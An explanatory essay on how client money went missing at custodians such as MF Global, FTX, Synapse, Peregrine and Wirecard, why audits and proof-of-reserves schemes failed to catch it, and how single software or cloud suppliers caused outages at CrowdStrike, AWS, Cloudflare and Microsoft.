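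In January 2017 a court ordered Corzine to pay $5 million and O'Brien $500,000. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in New York Orders Jon S. Corzine to Pay* (2017), the orders found that MF Global had unlawfully used nearly $1 billion of customer funds. By then the CFTC had abolished the looser rule for foreign trading. Under other new rules listed in Giddens's testimony, senior managers must approve in writing any withdrawal of more than 25% of the cushion that isn't for customers' benefit, and brokers must file their segregation figures every day. These rules would have slowed MF Global down, but daily reports are useful only if the figures in them are right.

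### FTX: an exception in the software

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both the crypto exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. When they collapsed in November 2022, over $8 billion of customer deposits was missing, according to the CFTC's original complaint (2022).

FTX customers' money reached Alameda in two ways. Alameda regularly accepted and held deposits that customers had intended for FTX, and FTX's code gave Alameda what the CFTC's amended complaint (2022) calls an essentially unlimited line of credit. One feature, the "allow negative flag", let Alameda complete transactions without having the funds. According to a CFTC press release (2022), customers' money went on luxury property, political contributions and investments that were hard to sell.

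FTX's ledger recorded Alameda's debt in an account without Alameda's name on it, so someone who looked up Alameda's balance would not have seen the debt. The Block's *FTX used 'weird Korean account' to mask Alameda liabilities, CFTC says* (2022) reports that the account's description was "FTX fiat old". MF Global's staff had to find money by hand every day and argued about it on recorded telephone lines. Alameda's exception was part of FTX's software, so it probably left a record of far fewer such conversations.

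Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud. Under FTX's bankruptcy plan, customers are due full payment, but in cash and at the prices of November 2022, when crypto was very cheap. If a customer's coin was worth $20 at the bankruptcy and $60 when the payment arrived, a $20 payment settles the whole claim but buys only a third of a coin. Mother Jones' *FTX's bankruptcy plan says customers are being paid back "in full"* (2026) reports that many customers feel shortchanged, and that one of them, the Italian artist Lidia Favario, argued in court for repayment in crypto.

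The disagreement is about whether FTX owed its customers coins or dollars. If the coins were still the customers' property, they were also entitled to the later rise in price. But FTX didn't have all the coins, so the estate would have had to buy the missing ones at the new price, and it might not have had enough money to repay everyone.

### Synapse: four banks and a ledger they couldn't open

Synapse connected about 100 financial apps to four banks. The apps' users believed their money was in a bank, and it was, but mostly in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger of what each user owned. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May, banks lost access to its systems and users lost access to their money. Federal deposit insurance did not pay out because none of the banks had failed.

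At the first count, the ledger showed $265 million and the banks held $180 million (NBC Los Angeles). A week later McWilliams gave the shortfall as a range of $65 million to $96 million, because the banks also held $31 million in interest and rebates that may have belonged to users. She listed the pooled money at each bank in mid-June.

| Bank | Pooled client money | What the bank knew about a shortfall |
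|---|---|---|
| AMG National Trust | $57.7 million | none |
| American Bank | $43,000 | none, but said other banks owed it about $2.3 million |
| Evolve | $46.9 million | couldn't yet tell |
| Lineage | $61.5 million | couldn't tell for users who weren't its direct customers |

Synapse had also opened demand deposit accounts outside the pools for some apps and their users. The cash in these accounts matched the ledger, but they held less than $7 million in total. PYMNTS's *Making Sense of For Benefit Accounts (FBOs) and FinTech’s Future* reports that Synapse's former chief executive said users' money in the pools might have been mixed with the apps' and Synapse's own.

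Only two former engineers knew the master passwords to one of the systems that stored the ledger, and they hadn't answered the trustee. She concluded that the pooled money belonged to the users, apart from an identifiable sum that Synapse held as a user of its own service. Synapse's creditors therefore couldn't take the users' money, but the trustee had no power to tell the banks whom to pay, or when, because a bankruptcy trustee can only direct what belongs to the bankrupt company.

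The banks eventually paid out the "vast majority" of the $219 million frozen in May 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Frozen Funds Still Unresolved as Synapse Bankruptcy Nears Conclusion*. The shortfall in customer funds predated the bankruptcy. The trustee's January 2025 report (Cravath, 2025) says that nobody had clearly established its size or source, and that the estate couldn't afford to find out.

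Some people lost access to most of their savings. One depositor had put about $53,000 into the app Yotta, and Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over Fund* (2025) reports that he still couldn't withdraw it in November 2025.

The CFPB, the American consumer-finance regulator, runs a fund for victims that it fills with fines from other cases. CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* explains that Synapse's own $1 penalty was enough to make its users eligible. On 28 November 2025 the agency allocated them $46,248,291 (CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund*), which would cover about half to three quarters of the estimated shortfall of $60 million to $90 million. PYMNTS's *Synapse Victims to Get $46 Million Repayment From CFPB* notes that it isn't clear how the agency chose the amount to allocate.

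### What segregation can't do

Segregating client assets mainly determines who gets them if a custodian goes bankrupt. The custodian's other creditors cannot claim assets that count as the clients'. American futures customers depend on this protection more than most investors do because they have no insurance scheme like the one for customers of securities brokers, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

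Segregating client money from the firm's own can't stop the people who operate the account from moving it. They can be caught only if somebody outside the firm knows both how much is in the account and how much there should be. At MF Global, JPMorgan could see the balance of the accounts it held but not what the firm owed its customers, and the regulators saw whatever the firm reported. Synapse's banks knew their own balances but lost access to the ledger showing what each customer was owed. An outsider who gets both figures from the custodian can still be deceived, as Peregrine's forged bank statements and Wirecard's missing escrow money showed. Segregation also doesn't stop governments from freezing assets, as they did with Russian assets at the securities depository Euroclear.

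Getting segregated assets back can take years as well. In June 2021 the British investment bank Dolfin went into special administration, a type of insolvency meant to return client assets quickly, but its clients were still waiting over four years later. The administrators proposed to pay out 66% of client money and hold back the rest for costs, but the High Court ordered them to declare a 90% payment by 31 January 2026. In April it barred them from taking the costs of these proceedings out of client assets, because their approach had been so misguided. This account comes from Mondaq's *UK High Court Orders £11 Million Distribution*, written by lawyers for the client who won.

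### What proof of reserves proves

After FTX collapsed, several crypto exchanges tried to reassure customers with "proof of reserves". An exchange publishes the blockchain addresses where it keeps its coins, and anyone can look up the balances. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) points out that an exchange must also prove that it controls the private keys to those addresses, and prove what it owes.

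The usual way to do the second part is with a Merkle tree, the structure that Certificate Transparency logs use. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) describes an early version by a developer named Maxwell, in which each customer's balance is one entry at the bottom of the tree. Each customer can check her balance against the published top hash.

If a customer's check succeeds, she knows that the exchange has acknowledged its debt to her. She can't add up what the exchange owes everyone else, because the other entries look like random strings. *LPOR* (2026) proposes publishing every balance under a code instead of a name, so that anyone can calculate the total. Outsiders can then see the size of each balance but not whose it is.

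A custodian can still understate the public total of what it owes. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) warns that it can leave accounts out of the tree and still produce a valid proof. An exchange that owes 100 and holds 80 only has to omit accounts worth 20 to appear solvent. The owners of those accounts could detect the omission by checking, but few customers check. If the exchange leaves out 200 accounts at random and each customer has a 1% chance of checking, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. But a dishonest exchange would leave out customers who hadn't logged in for years, which would make detection less likely.

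It could also enter a debtor as a customer with a negative balance. If customers are owed 100 and an affiliate's balance is −20, the total is 80, which the reserves cover exactly. This is close to how FTX recorded Alameda's debt. LPOR prevents negative entries by allowing only balances of zero or more.

The proof of assets has weaknesses too. Two exchanges can lend each other coins for the day of the proof, and a custodian can move its coins away an hour later. An older protocol called Provisions has an optional check against this kind of collusion between exchanges. None of these methods reveals an ordinary bank loan that the exchange left off its books. A good proof of reserves can expose a poorly hidden shortfall and makes lying harder, but the exchange compiles the list of debts, and FTX's managers could have compiled a false one.

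### Failures and rule changes since 2025

On 22 October 2025 Nevada's regulator ordered Fortress Trust, a crypto custodian, to stop taking assets from clients. The regulator found that Fortress's assets were "wholly inadequate" to meet its obligations, according to Protos' *Scott Purcell-linked Fortress Trust fails like Prime Trust before it*. Prime Trust, which failed earlier, had owed clients $85.6 million in cash and held $2.9 million, or about 3%. Regulators said it had paid some clients' withdrawals with other clients' money. Its records are so poor that it is still very hard to tell what each client was owed. That matters for Coinmetro, which may have withdrawn no more than it had deposited. In June 2026 Coinmetro suspended withdrawals and applied to an Estonian court for reorganisation, blaming the failure of a provider it didn't name.

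The Canadian exchange Catalyx went into receivership in January 2026. Its records showed US$14 million in client assets, but the receiver found only about $150,000. BetaKit's *Calgary crypto exchange Catalyx permanently barred from operating* reports that Alberta's securities regulator fined the chief executive $90,000 and would have penalized him more harshly if he hadn't put $950,000 into the receivership. The regulator doesn't recover missing assets for clients, many of whom have been waiting since 2023.

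Two more exchanges failed in the summer of 2026, according to *AscendEX, Knaken, and Zondacrypto* (2026), an opinionated piece on the crypto news site The Merkle. The Dutch platform Knaken went offline in June owing roughly €7 million to about 30,000 customers, and a court declared it bankrupt. AscendEX closed on 1 July and told users it couldn't guarantee they would get everything back. Both firms, like Coinmetro, were struggling with the EU's new licensing rules for crypto companies. The rules may have exposed shortfalls that already existed, but a company that is missing client assets also has an obvious reason to blame the rules.

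American regulators are considering looser custody rules. Investment advisers with custody of client assets must generally keep them with a qualified custodian, such as a bank, and have an accountant make a surprise check every year. Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes Modernization Of Adviser And Fund Custody Rules* (2026) explains that on 1 October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a way for advisers to hold clients' crypto themselves. Holding it themselves would remove the risk that an outside custodian fails, but the adviser could then control both the assets and the records. Advisers to pooled funds can already send investors audited accounts instead of having the surprise check. Under the proposal, the auditors of those accounts would no longer have to be registered with the American audit regulator or open to its inspections.

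## Auditors who vouched for what they had not checked

Most clients of a custodian, the third party that holds their money, never see its accounts. They rely on another third party, an auditor, to check them. The auditor's signed statement, or attestation, is of little use if the custodian made up the evidence, or if the auditor would rather not find problems because the custodian pays its fee.

### What an attestation adds

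Suppose there are 1,000 brokers, and 50 of them hold less client money than they claim. An auditor asks each broker's bank for the balance. If the banks reply directly to the auditor and this exposes 45 of the 50, 955 brokers pass and only five of them are short of client money. A client who picks a broker that passed has cut her risk of choosing a short one from 5% to about 0.5%.

Now suppose each broker can write the bank's reply itself. All 1,000 pass, and the client's risk is still 5%. In general,

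odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if the money is there) / P(pass if it is missing).

With direct replies, the fraction is 1/0.1, so the odds that the money is there rise from 19:1 to 190:1. If the broker controls the reply, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The signature and letterhead look the same either way, so the client can't tell which kind of pass she has. If the audit stops her from asking questions, she may be worse off than with no audit.

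An auditor can also get reliable evidence about the wrong thing. For example, eMudhra's auditors watched a key ceremony but listed no mathematical test of the finished keys.

### Peregrine's post-office box

Russell Wasendorf founded and owned Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa. He told its auditor and the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, that Peregrine's segregated customer account at U.S. Bank contained $200 million or more. The account's average balance from May 2005 was $15.7 million, according to CFTC (2013).

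To confirm a balance, an auditor normally sends the bank a form, which a bank officer signs and returns. According to Finance Magnates' *US authorities ban PFG auditor permanently one year after firm failure*, Peregrine's auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, let the company's accounting staff prepare the form, identify the recipient and supply the envelope. She posted the form to a box that Wasendorf secretly controlled, and he forged a bank employee's signature to confirm the false balance. The regulator permanently barred her from practising before it and made her give up her payment for the 2011 audit (CFTC, 2013).

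She wrote to "the bank" and got a signed answer, so her file would have looked complete, but she had used an address that Peregrine had supplied.

The bank knew the true balance. The regulator, the CFTC, later sued the bank, and its *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013) alleges that the bank's computer system carried the note "no account balance confirmations authorized on acct" at Wasendorf's request. Wasendorf's banker had reviewed a 2004 Peregrine financial statement that showed about $90 million at the bank, although the account never held more than $54 million.

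The complaint also describes a confirmation that reached the right person. In May 2011 the banker received a form from the NFA, filled in the true balance of $7.1 million and sent it back. She told Wasendorf and gave him a copy of the form. He entered $218,650,550 on the copy and sent it to the NFA as well. If this account is right, the NFA received both the true figure and one about 31 times as large, and the fraud continued for another year.

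In 2012 the NFA began confirming balances through an electronic service that connected it directly with the bank, so Wasendorf had no letter to intercept. On 9 July, with the authorities about to discover the fraud, he attempted suicide and left a note confessing to it. Peregrine had just claimed to hold over $220 million in customer funds but held about $5.1 million, according to Legal Newsline's *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial*. More than 24,000 customers lost most of what they had invested, and Wasendorf got 50 years in prison.

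### Wirecard and the trustee's word

Wirecard was a German payments company and a member of the DAX, the index of the country's biggest listed firms. It reported large profits from card payments that three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines supposedly handled for it. It claimed that a trustee held much of the money in escrow accounts in Asia. According to ESMA's *Fast track peer review report*, Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion of this money was missing. Recent reports from the trial of its managers put the sum at €1.7 billion.

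To check the balance of an ordinary account, an auditor asks the client's bank. Here the bank's customer was a trustee, and the auditor, EY, relied on documents from that trustee. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank for direct confirmation of the balance, which was supposedly as much as €1 billion.

Wirecard had hired another accounting firm, KPMG, in October 2019 to investigate the newspaper's allegations of false accounting. The trustee quit shortly afterwards and didn't cooperate, and KPMG never got original bank records for €1 billion of payments, according to The Finanser's *Wirecard versus The Financial Times* (2020). KPMG's report, as quoted by the investors' lawyers Schirp & Partner, adds that the bank's confirmations and statements for the trust accounts never arrived. NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party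 profits* reports that KPMG could not adequately establish whether the partners' transactions from 2016 to 2018 existed.

Wirecard presented KPMG's report as good news. Its *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), published on 28 April, announced that KPMG had identified no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery. But KPMG hadn't found the money either. Five days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) described the partner revenues as verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". It listed balance confirmations from the partners and trustees among the documents KPMG had received, but these were the people whose honesty was in doubt.

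By June a new trustee supposedly held the money at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were false. EY, which had approved Wirecard's false accounts for 2014 to 2018, refused to approve the accounts for 2019.

In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000, less than 0.03% of the missing sum. It also barred EY for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest firms, which probably cost EY more than the fine.

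Shareholders have had little success against EY so far. In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court refused to let them pursue EY in a model case, a procedure that decides shared questions for many investors at once. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* explains that this procedure covers false information given to the capital market, and that Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the accounts with EY's approval attached. Under this law, EY therefore hadn't given investors any information, even though they relied on its signature.

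Wirecard investors can still sue EY individually. The lead claimant's lawyers welcomed the ruling because all the suspended suits can now resume. They call the evidence overwhelming, though they have an interest in saying so. They also acknowledge the court's remark that EY is liable only for intentional, immoral harm, so carelessness alone would not be enough (Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026)). Heise's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2025) reports that the same court gave Wirecard's insolvency administrator access to confidential EY material.

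In the criminal trial, nobody disputes that there was a fraud worth billions. The judges have shown the defendants sham contracts and forged account balances, and the administrator has found no trace of the money, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026). The former chief executive, Markus Braun, says that others deceived him. The verdict is planned for 14 January 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard*, though it could be delayed.

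### Madoff, who kept his own records

Bernard Madoff had no outside custodian, so for most purposes he didn't need to forge a bank's reply. His New York firm chose the investments, supposedly made the trades and held the shares, and printed the clients' statements. When he confessed in December 2008, those statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. His auditor was a tiny firm whose one active accountant later admitted he had not done proper audits.

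The Depository Trust Company, America's central depository for shares, still had an independent record of what Madoff held, because it records how many shares each of its member firms has. In 2009 the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reported on why the agency's staff had missed the fraud. They had looked into Madoff's business five times since 1992 after a series of complaints, but never confirmed his trades with an independent party.

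Comparing Madoff's statements with the depository's records for a single day would have been enough to reveal that shares were missing. On 31 January 2005, his statement to one fund showed about $2.5 billion of shares in large American companies, but the depository's records showed that his whole firm held less than $18 million of them.

In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository. He later told the inspector general that he had assumed they would check it and catch him within days. Earlier examiners had asked a bank he claimed to clear trades through about his account, and the bank replied that there had been no activity in it for the period in question. As with the NFA's form in 2011, the examiners received the right answer but didn't follow it up, perhaps because they were investigating other suspicions and weren't asking whether the shares existed.

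### The experiment in Gujarat

Madoff didn't choose or pay the SEC's examiners, but most firms choose and pay their own auditors. If strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones, auditors have a financial incentive to be lenient, which is a form of capture.

Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The scheme already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

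Hardly anyone believed the results of the plants' pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

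| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | the plant | a random draw |
| Who paid | the plant | a central fund |
| Fee | about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | none announced | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | none | in the second year |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

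Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when the true share was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Even if all of that 7% really were over the limit, so were 52 of every 93 plants that passed, or 56%, which is only slightly below the 59% for all plants.

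The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully when the plant didn't choose or pay them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread in the readings). The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

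Because the four changes came as a package, we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. There is weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The three-year limit on keeping the same auditor had clearly not been enough by itself, though reformers elsewhere often propose such limits. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, so the results on reporting cover only those that did. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find ways around a new system, such as side payments.

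### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold investors slices of the payments. Losses hit the lowest slice first and the top slice last, so rating agencies gave most top slices AAA, their best grade. The bank that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

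One explanation is that issuers pay for their own ratings. Suppose three agencies are honest, but each has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly rating a bad security AAA. The chance that at least one offers AAA is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and an issuer that can see all three opinions before hiring can choose that agency. Shopping around can therefore more than double the error rate even if no agency is corrupt, and the rate rises further if agencies loosen their standards to win business.

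Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support the payment explanation. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one rating agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team handling new business. The gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

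The competing explanation is that the agencies' models were wrong. Suppose two mortgage bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and a top slice loses money only if both default. The top slice has a 1% chance of loss if the defaults are independent, but a 10% chance if the bonds always default together, for example because house prices fall across the country. The models relied on data from years in which house prices had mostly risen, and they badly underestimated how many borrowers would default together. Some of the banks that created these securities kept billions of dollars' worth and took huge losses, which is hard to explain if everyone in the business knew the ratings were false. Issuers had also paid for corporate bond ratings for decades without a comparable failure, although mortgage issuers were fewer and each brought an agency much more business.

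The two explanations overlap, because money can affect which model an agency uses. In a $1.375 billion settlement in 2015, Standard & Poor's acknowledged that the effect on its relations with issuers had influenced its decisions about testing and introducing updates to one of its rating models. In a study of 916 securities of the most complex kind, Griffin and Tang found that an agency had often made the AAA slice bigger than its own model justified, and that securities with larger adjustments were downgraded more severely. So model error probably explains why even people risking their own money misjudged the securities, while payment helps explain why agencies were slow to correct their models and sometimes overrode them.

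### What worked, and its limits

Direct confirmation is cheap and can expose a fraud very quickly, as it did at Peregrine. The checker has to find the bank's address independently and treat the bank's answer as better evidence than anything the client sends afterwards. Confirmation also depends on honest bank staff. After Wirecard collapsed, both Philippine banks said that junior employees seemed to have been involved in the false documents. A confirmed balance covers only one moment and, as at MF Global, doesn't show how much the firm owes its customers.

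Taking the choice of auditor away from the client removes the reward for leniency. In Gujarat this meant almost doubling the fee to 45,000 rupees, still only about $900. Far fewer firms could audit a multinational bank, which takes large teams and years of experience, and a random draw would sometimes pick a poor one. Whoever makes the assignments could also be lazy or corrupt. Governments have mostly preferred milder reforms. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law put auditors of listed companies under a new oversight body and limited the other services they could sell to clients. Three former SEC chairmen argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, but it wasn't adopted. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

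Re-checks can discourage false reports even if they cover only a small part of the work. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one re-measured. But the re-checkers must be independent too, and they must be able to measure the same thing again. A college can return to a chimney after ten days, and a second auditor can ask the bank for the same balance. A AAA rating on a 30-year mortgage security is harder to check, because it may take years of defaults to show that the rating was wrong, and by then the agency has been paid.

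## Outages that began at one software or cloud supplier

Customers trust software and cloud suppliers to keep something running, such as a database or the security software on a laptop, and often to change it whenever the supplier sees fit. Most of these suppliers don't vouch for anyone or guarantee a payment. A supplier can fail its customers without fraud or gambling, and thousands of firms may then stop work at the same moment.

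### Why a shared supplier changes the odds

Suppose 100 firms are each down on 1% of days because of a computer failure. On an average day one of them is down, whether each has its own supplier or they all share one. If the suppliers fail independently, the chance that ten or more firms are down on the same day is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k), for k from 10 to 100,

which is about 0.000000076. That is one day in 13 million, or once in roughly 36,000 years. If the firms share a supplier, all 100 are down together three or four days a year.

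How much this matters depends on whether customers can turn to another firm. If one pharmacy's computers fail, patients can go to another pharmacy, but if all 100 fail, they have nowhere to go. A simple model sets the harm equal to the square of the number of firms that are down. The average daily harm is then 1.99 with independent suppliers and 100 with a shared one (0.01 × 100²), about 50 times as much.

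Sharing a supplier can also reduce disruption. If a delivery needs five firms to be working on the same day, and each supplier is down on 1% of days, outages stop the delivery on 4.9% of days (1 − 0.99⁵) when the firms use independent suppliers, but on only 1% when they share one. Firms that depend on one another may therefore be better off sharing a supplier, while those that could stand in for one another are better off using different ones.

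### CrowdStrike: a rule with one field too many

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early so that malicious programs can't start before it. An error in that part can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike often sends customers small files of rules for spotting new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash:

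1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values.
2. In the tests and the first releases, the rules accepted anything in field 21, so the program never had to look at it.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required something specific in field 21.
4. CrowdStrike's checking software passed the rule, because it also assumed that there would be 21 values.
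5. On customers' computers, the program looked for the missing value, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had released four earlier files of this type in March and April without trouble, according to a summary by the consulting firm Kepner-Tregoe. The magazine Intelligent Tech Channels reports that the company relied on its original tests, those earlier successes and its checking software when it released the July rules. But the earlier files would have worked with or without the fault, so their success was not evidence that the fault was absent.

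New versions of Falcon for Windows go through Microsoft's certification tests, but its rule files count as data, so CrowdStrike could send them straight to customers without those tests. Customers could not hold the files back. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then.

Many of these machines crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Somebody had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and a machine with an encrypted disk often also needed a recovery key. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines online and running Falcon was back to about 99% of its usual level.

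### Amazon Web Services: an empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. Many of its services rely on DynamoDB, one of its databases, and find it by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS). Software constantly updates DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records without a person approving each change.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this software deleted a record it should have kept. A program called the Planner writes new lists of addresses, known as plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently so that the updates continue if one of them fails. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, two of the copies collided:

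1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started to apply it, but was unusually slow.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans. Enactor B applied one of them and began to delete old ones.
3. Enactor A, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia with its old one.
4. Enactor B deleted that old plan, which left the address record empty.

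An error that appears only when events happen in a particular order is called a race condition. This one also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. AWS had added the extra Enactors for reliability, but a single Enactor could not have failed this way.

Programs that tried to reach DynamoDB through the main address immediately failed to connect. Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the record after about two and a half hours. By then, a system that manages AWS's physical machines had lost its connection to many of them because it depended on DynamoDB. It tried to reconnect to them all, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before finishing and were queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

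New servers then started without working network connections because another system had a backlog. Automatic health checks wrongly marked some healthy equipment as broken and took it out of service, until engineers also turned off part of that safeguard. AWS says the outage lasted 14.5 hours. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a firm that monitors the internet from outside, gives a duration of over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected.

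Rented servers that were already running kept working throughout, but some of the damage spread well beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, an AWS data service, couldn't run queries in any region, because Redshift checked their credentials in Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but a subsystem then sent it wrong account information, so the site blocked customers who wanted to report a problem. AWS had designed the site to cope if that subsystem didn't respond, but not if it returned wrong information.

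### Cloudflare: a file that was too long

Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare, which can use a model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The features the model uses are listed in a file, which software rebuilds every five minutes and sends to Cloudflare's whole network.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, partly to stop one user's bad query from affecting others. The change caused the query that built a feature file to return duplicate entries. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software that read it could handle at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and visitors began to see error pages about 20 minutes after the change. Cloudflare (2025) published this explanation the same day.

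At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each rebuild could produce either a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence, and some engineers took that as further evidence of an attack. For part of the outage, most customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that was down. Engineers replaced the bad file at 14:30. Everything was back to normal at 17:06, after they had restarted other services and dealt with a backlog of login attempts.

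Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. It lasted about 25 minutes and came from a configuration change meant to protect customers against a newly discovered security flaw. In February 2026 a Cloudflare clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to withdraw every customer address block on a list, and withdrew about 1,100 before engineers stopped it. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists that outage as lasting six hours.

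### CME and the cooling system

People can depend on a supplier without knowing it exists. On the night of 27 November 2025, trading at CME, the American exchange and clearing group, stopped for about ten hours because the cooling failed at a data centre near Chicago. Workers there had reportedly not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME had sold the building to a company called CyrusOne in 2016 and rented space in it. A fund that hedged with CME's futures therefore depended, through its broker and CME, on whoever maintained CyrusOne's cooling equipment.

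CME had a backup site near New York but didn't switch to it, because at first it expected the cooling to return quickly. The trading halt came on Thanksgiving night, when trading is light. Its cost is hard to estimate, since a trader who can't sell may miss a profit or escape a loss.

In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of the three zones in Google's London cloud region. Haranas reports that the fault disrupted services for about six hours and affected businesses including Royal Mail, HSBC and Lloyds.

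### Microsoft, November 2026

Haranas puts Microsoft's 12 November outage first in a list of the year's ten biggest. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 the next. Most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, couldn't open their mailboxes.

Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* says that some British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, a pharmacists' association warned of late prescriptions, and a European bond repurchase was halted. OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the tools that connect their AI models to Microsoft 365, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

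The fault was in the gateway servers, which receive users' requests and pass them on. In July Microsoft had begun installing a fix on them that had a defect of its own, which could make a busy server freeze. The defect appeared only under certain loads and was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker ones. The defect caused no problems for more than three months.

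Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to the defect combined with three ordinary conditions: maintenance had reduced the number of servers, traffic from Teams (its chat and meeting service) had moved to the gateways that handled email, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with all three conditions at once.

When a server froze, the system sent its users to other servers, as designed. Suppose 100 servers each run at 60% of capacity. If 40 of them fail, the other 60 can just carry the load. But if a defect makes servers freeze at 75% of capacity, the system can lose only 19. With 14 already out for maintenance, six more failures are enough to bring down the rest. At Microsoft, almost 14% of capacity was out, and over 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old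 bug behind global M365 outage*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* applies the 80% figure only to North America. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault disabled them.

Microsoft took about three hours to realise that it was short of working servers rather than facing a surge in traffic. Engineers then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and put it back. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes the company's explanation that waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed many of the returning servers.

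### Why fixing the cause wasn't enough
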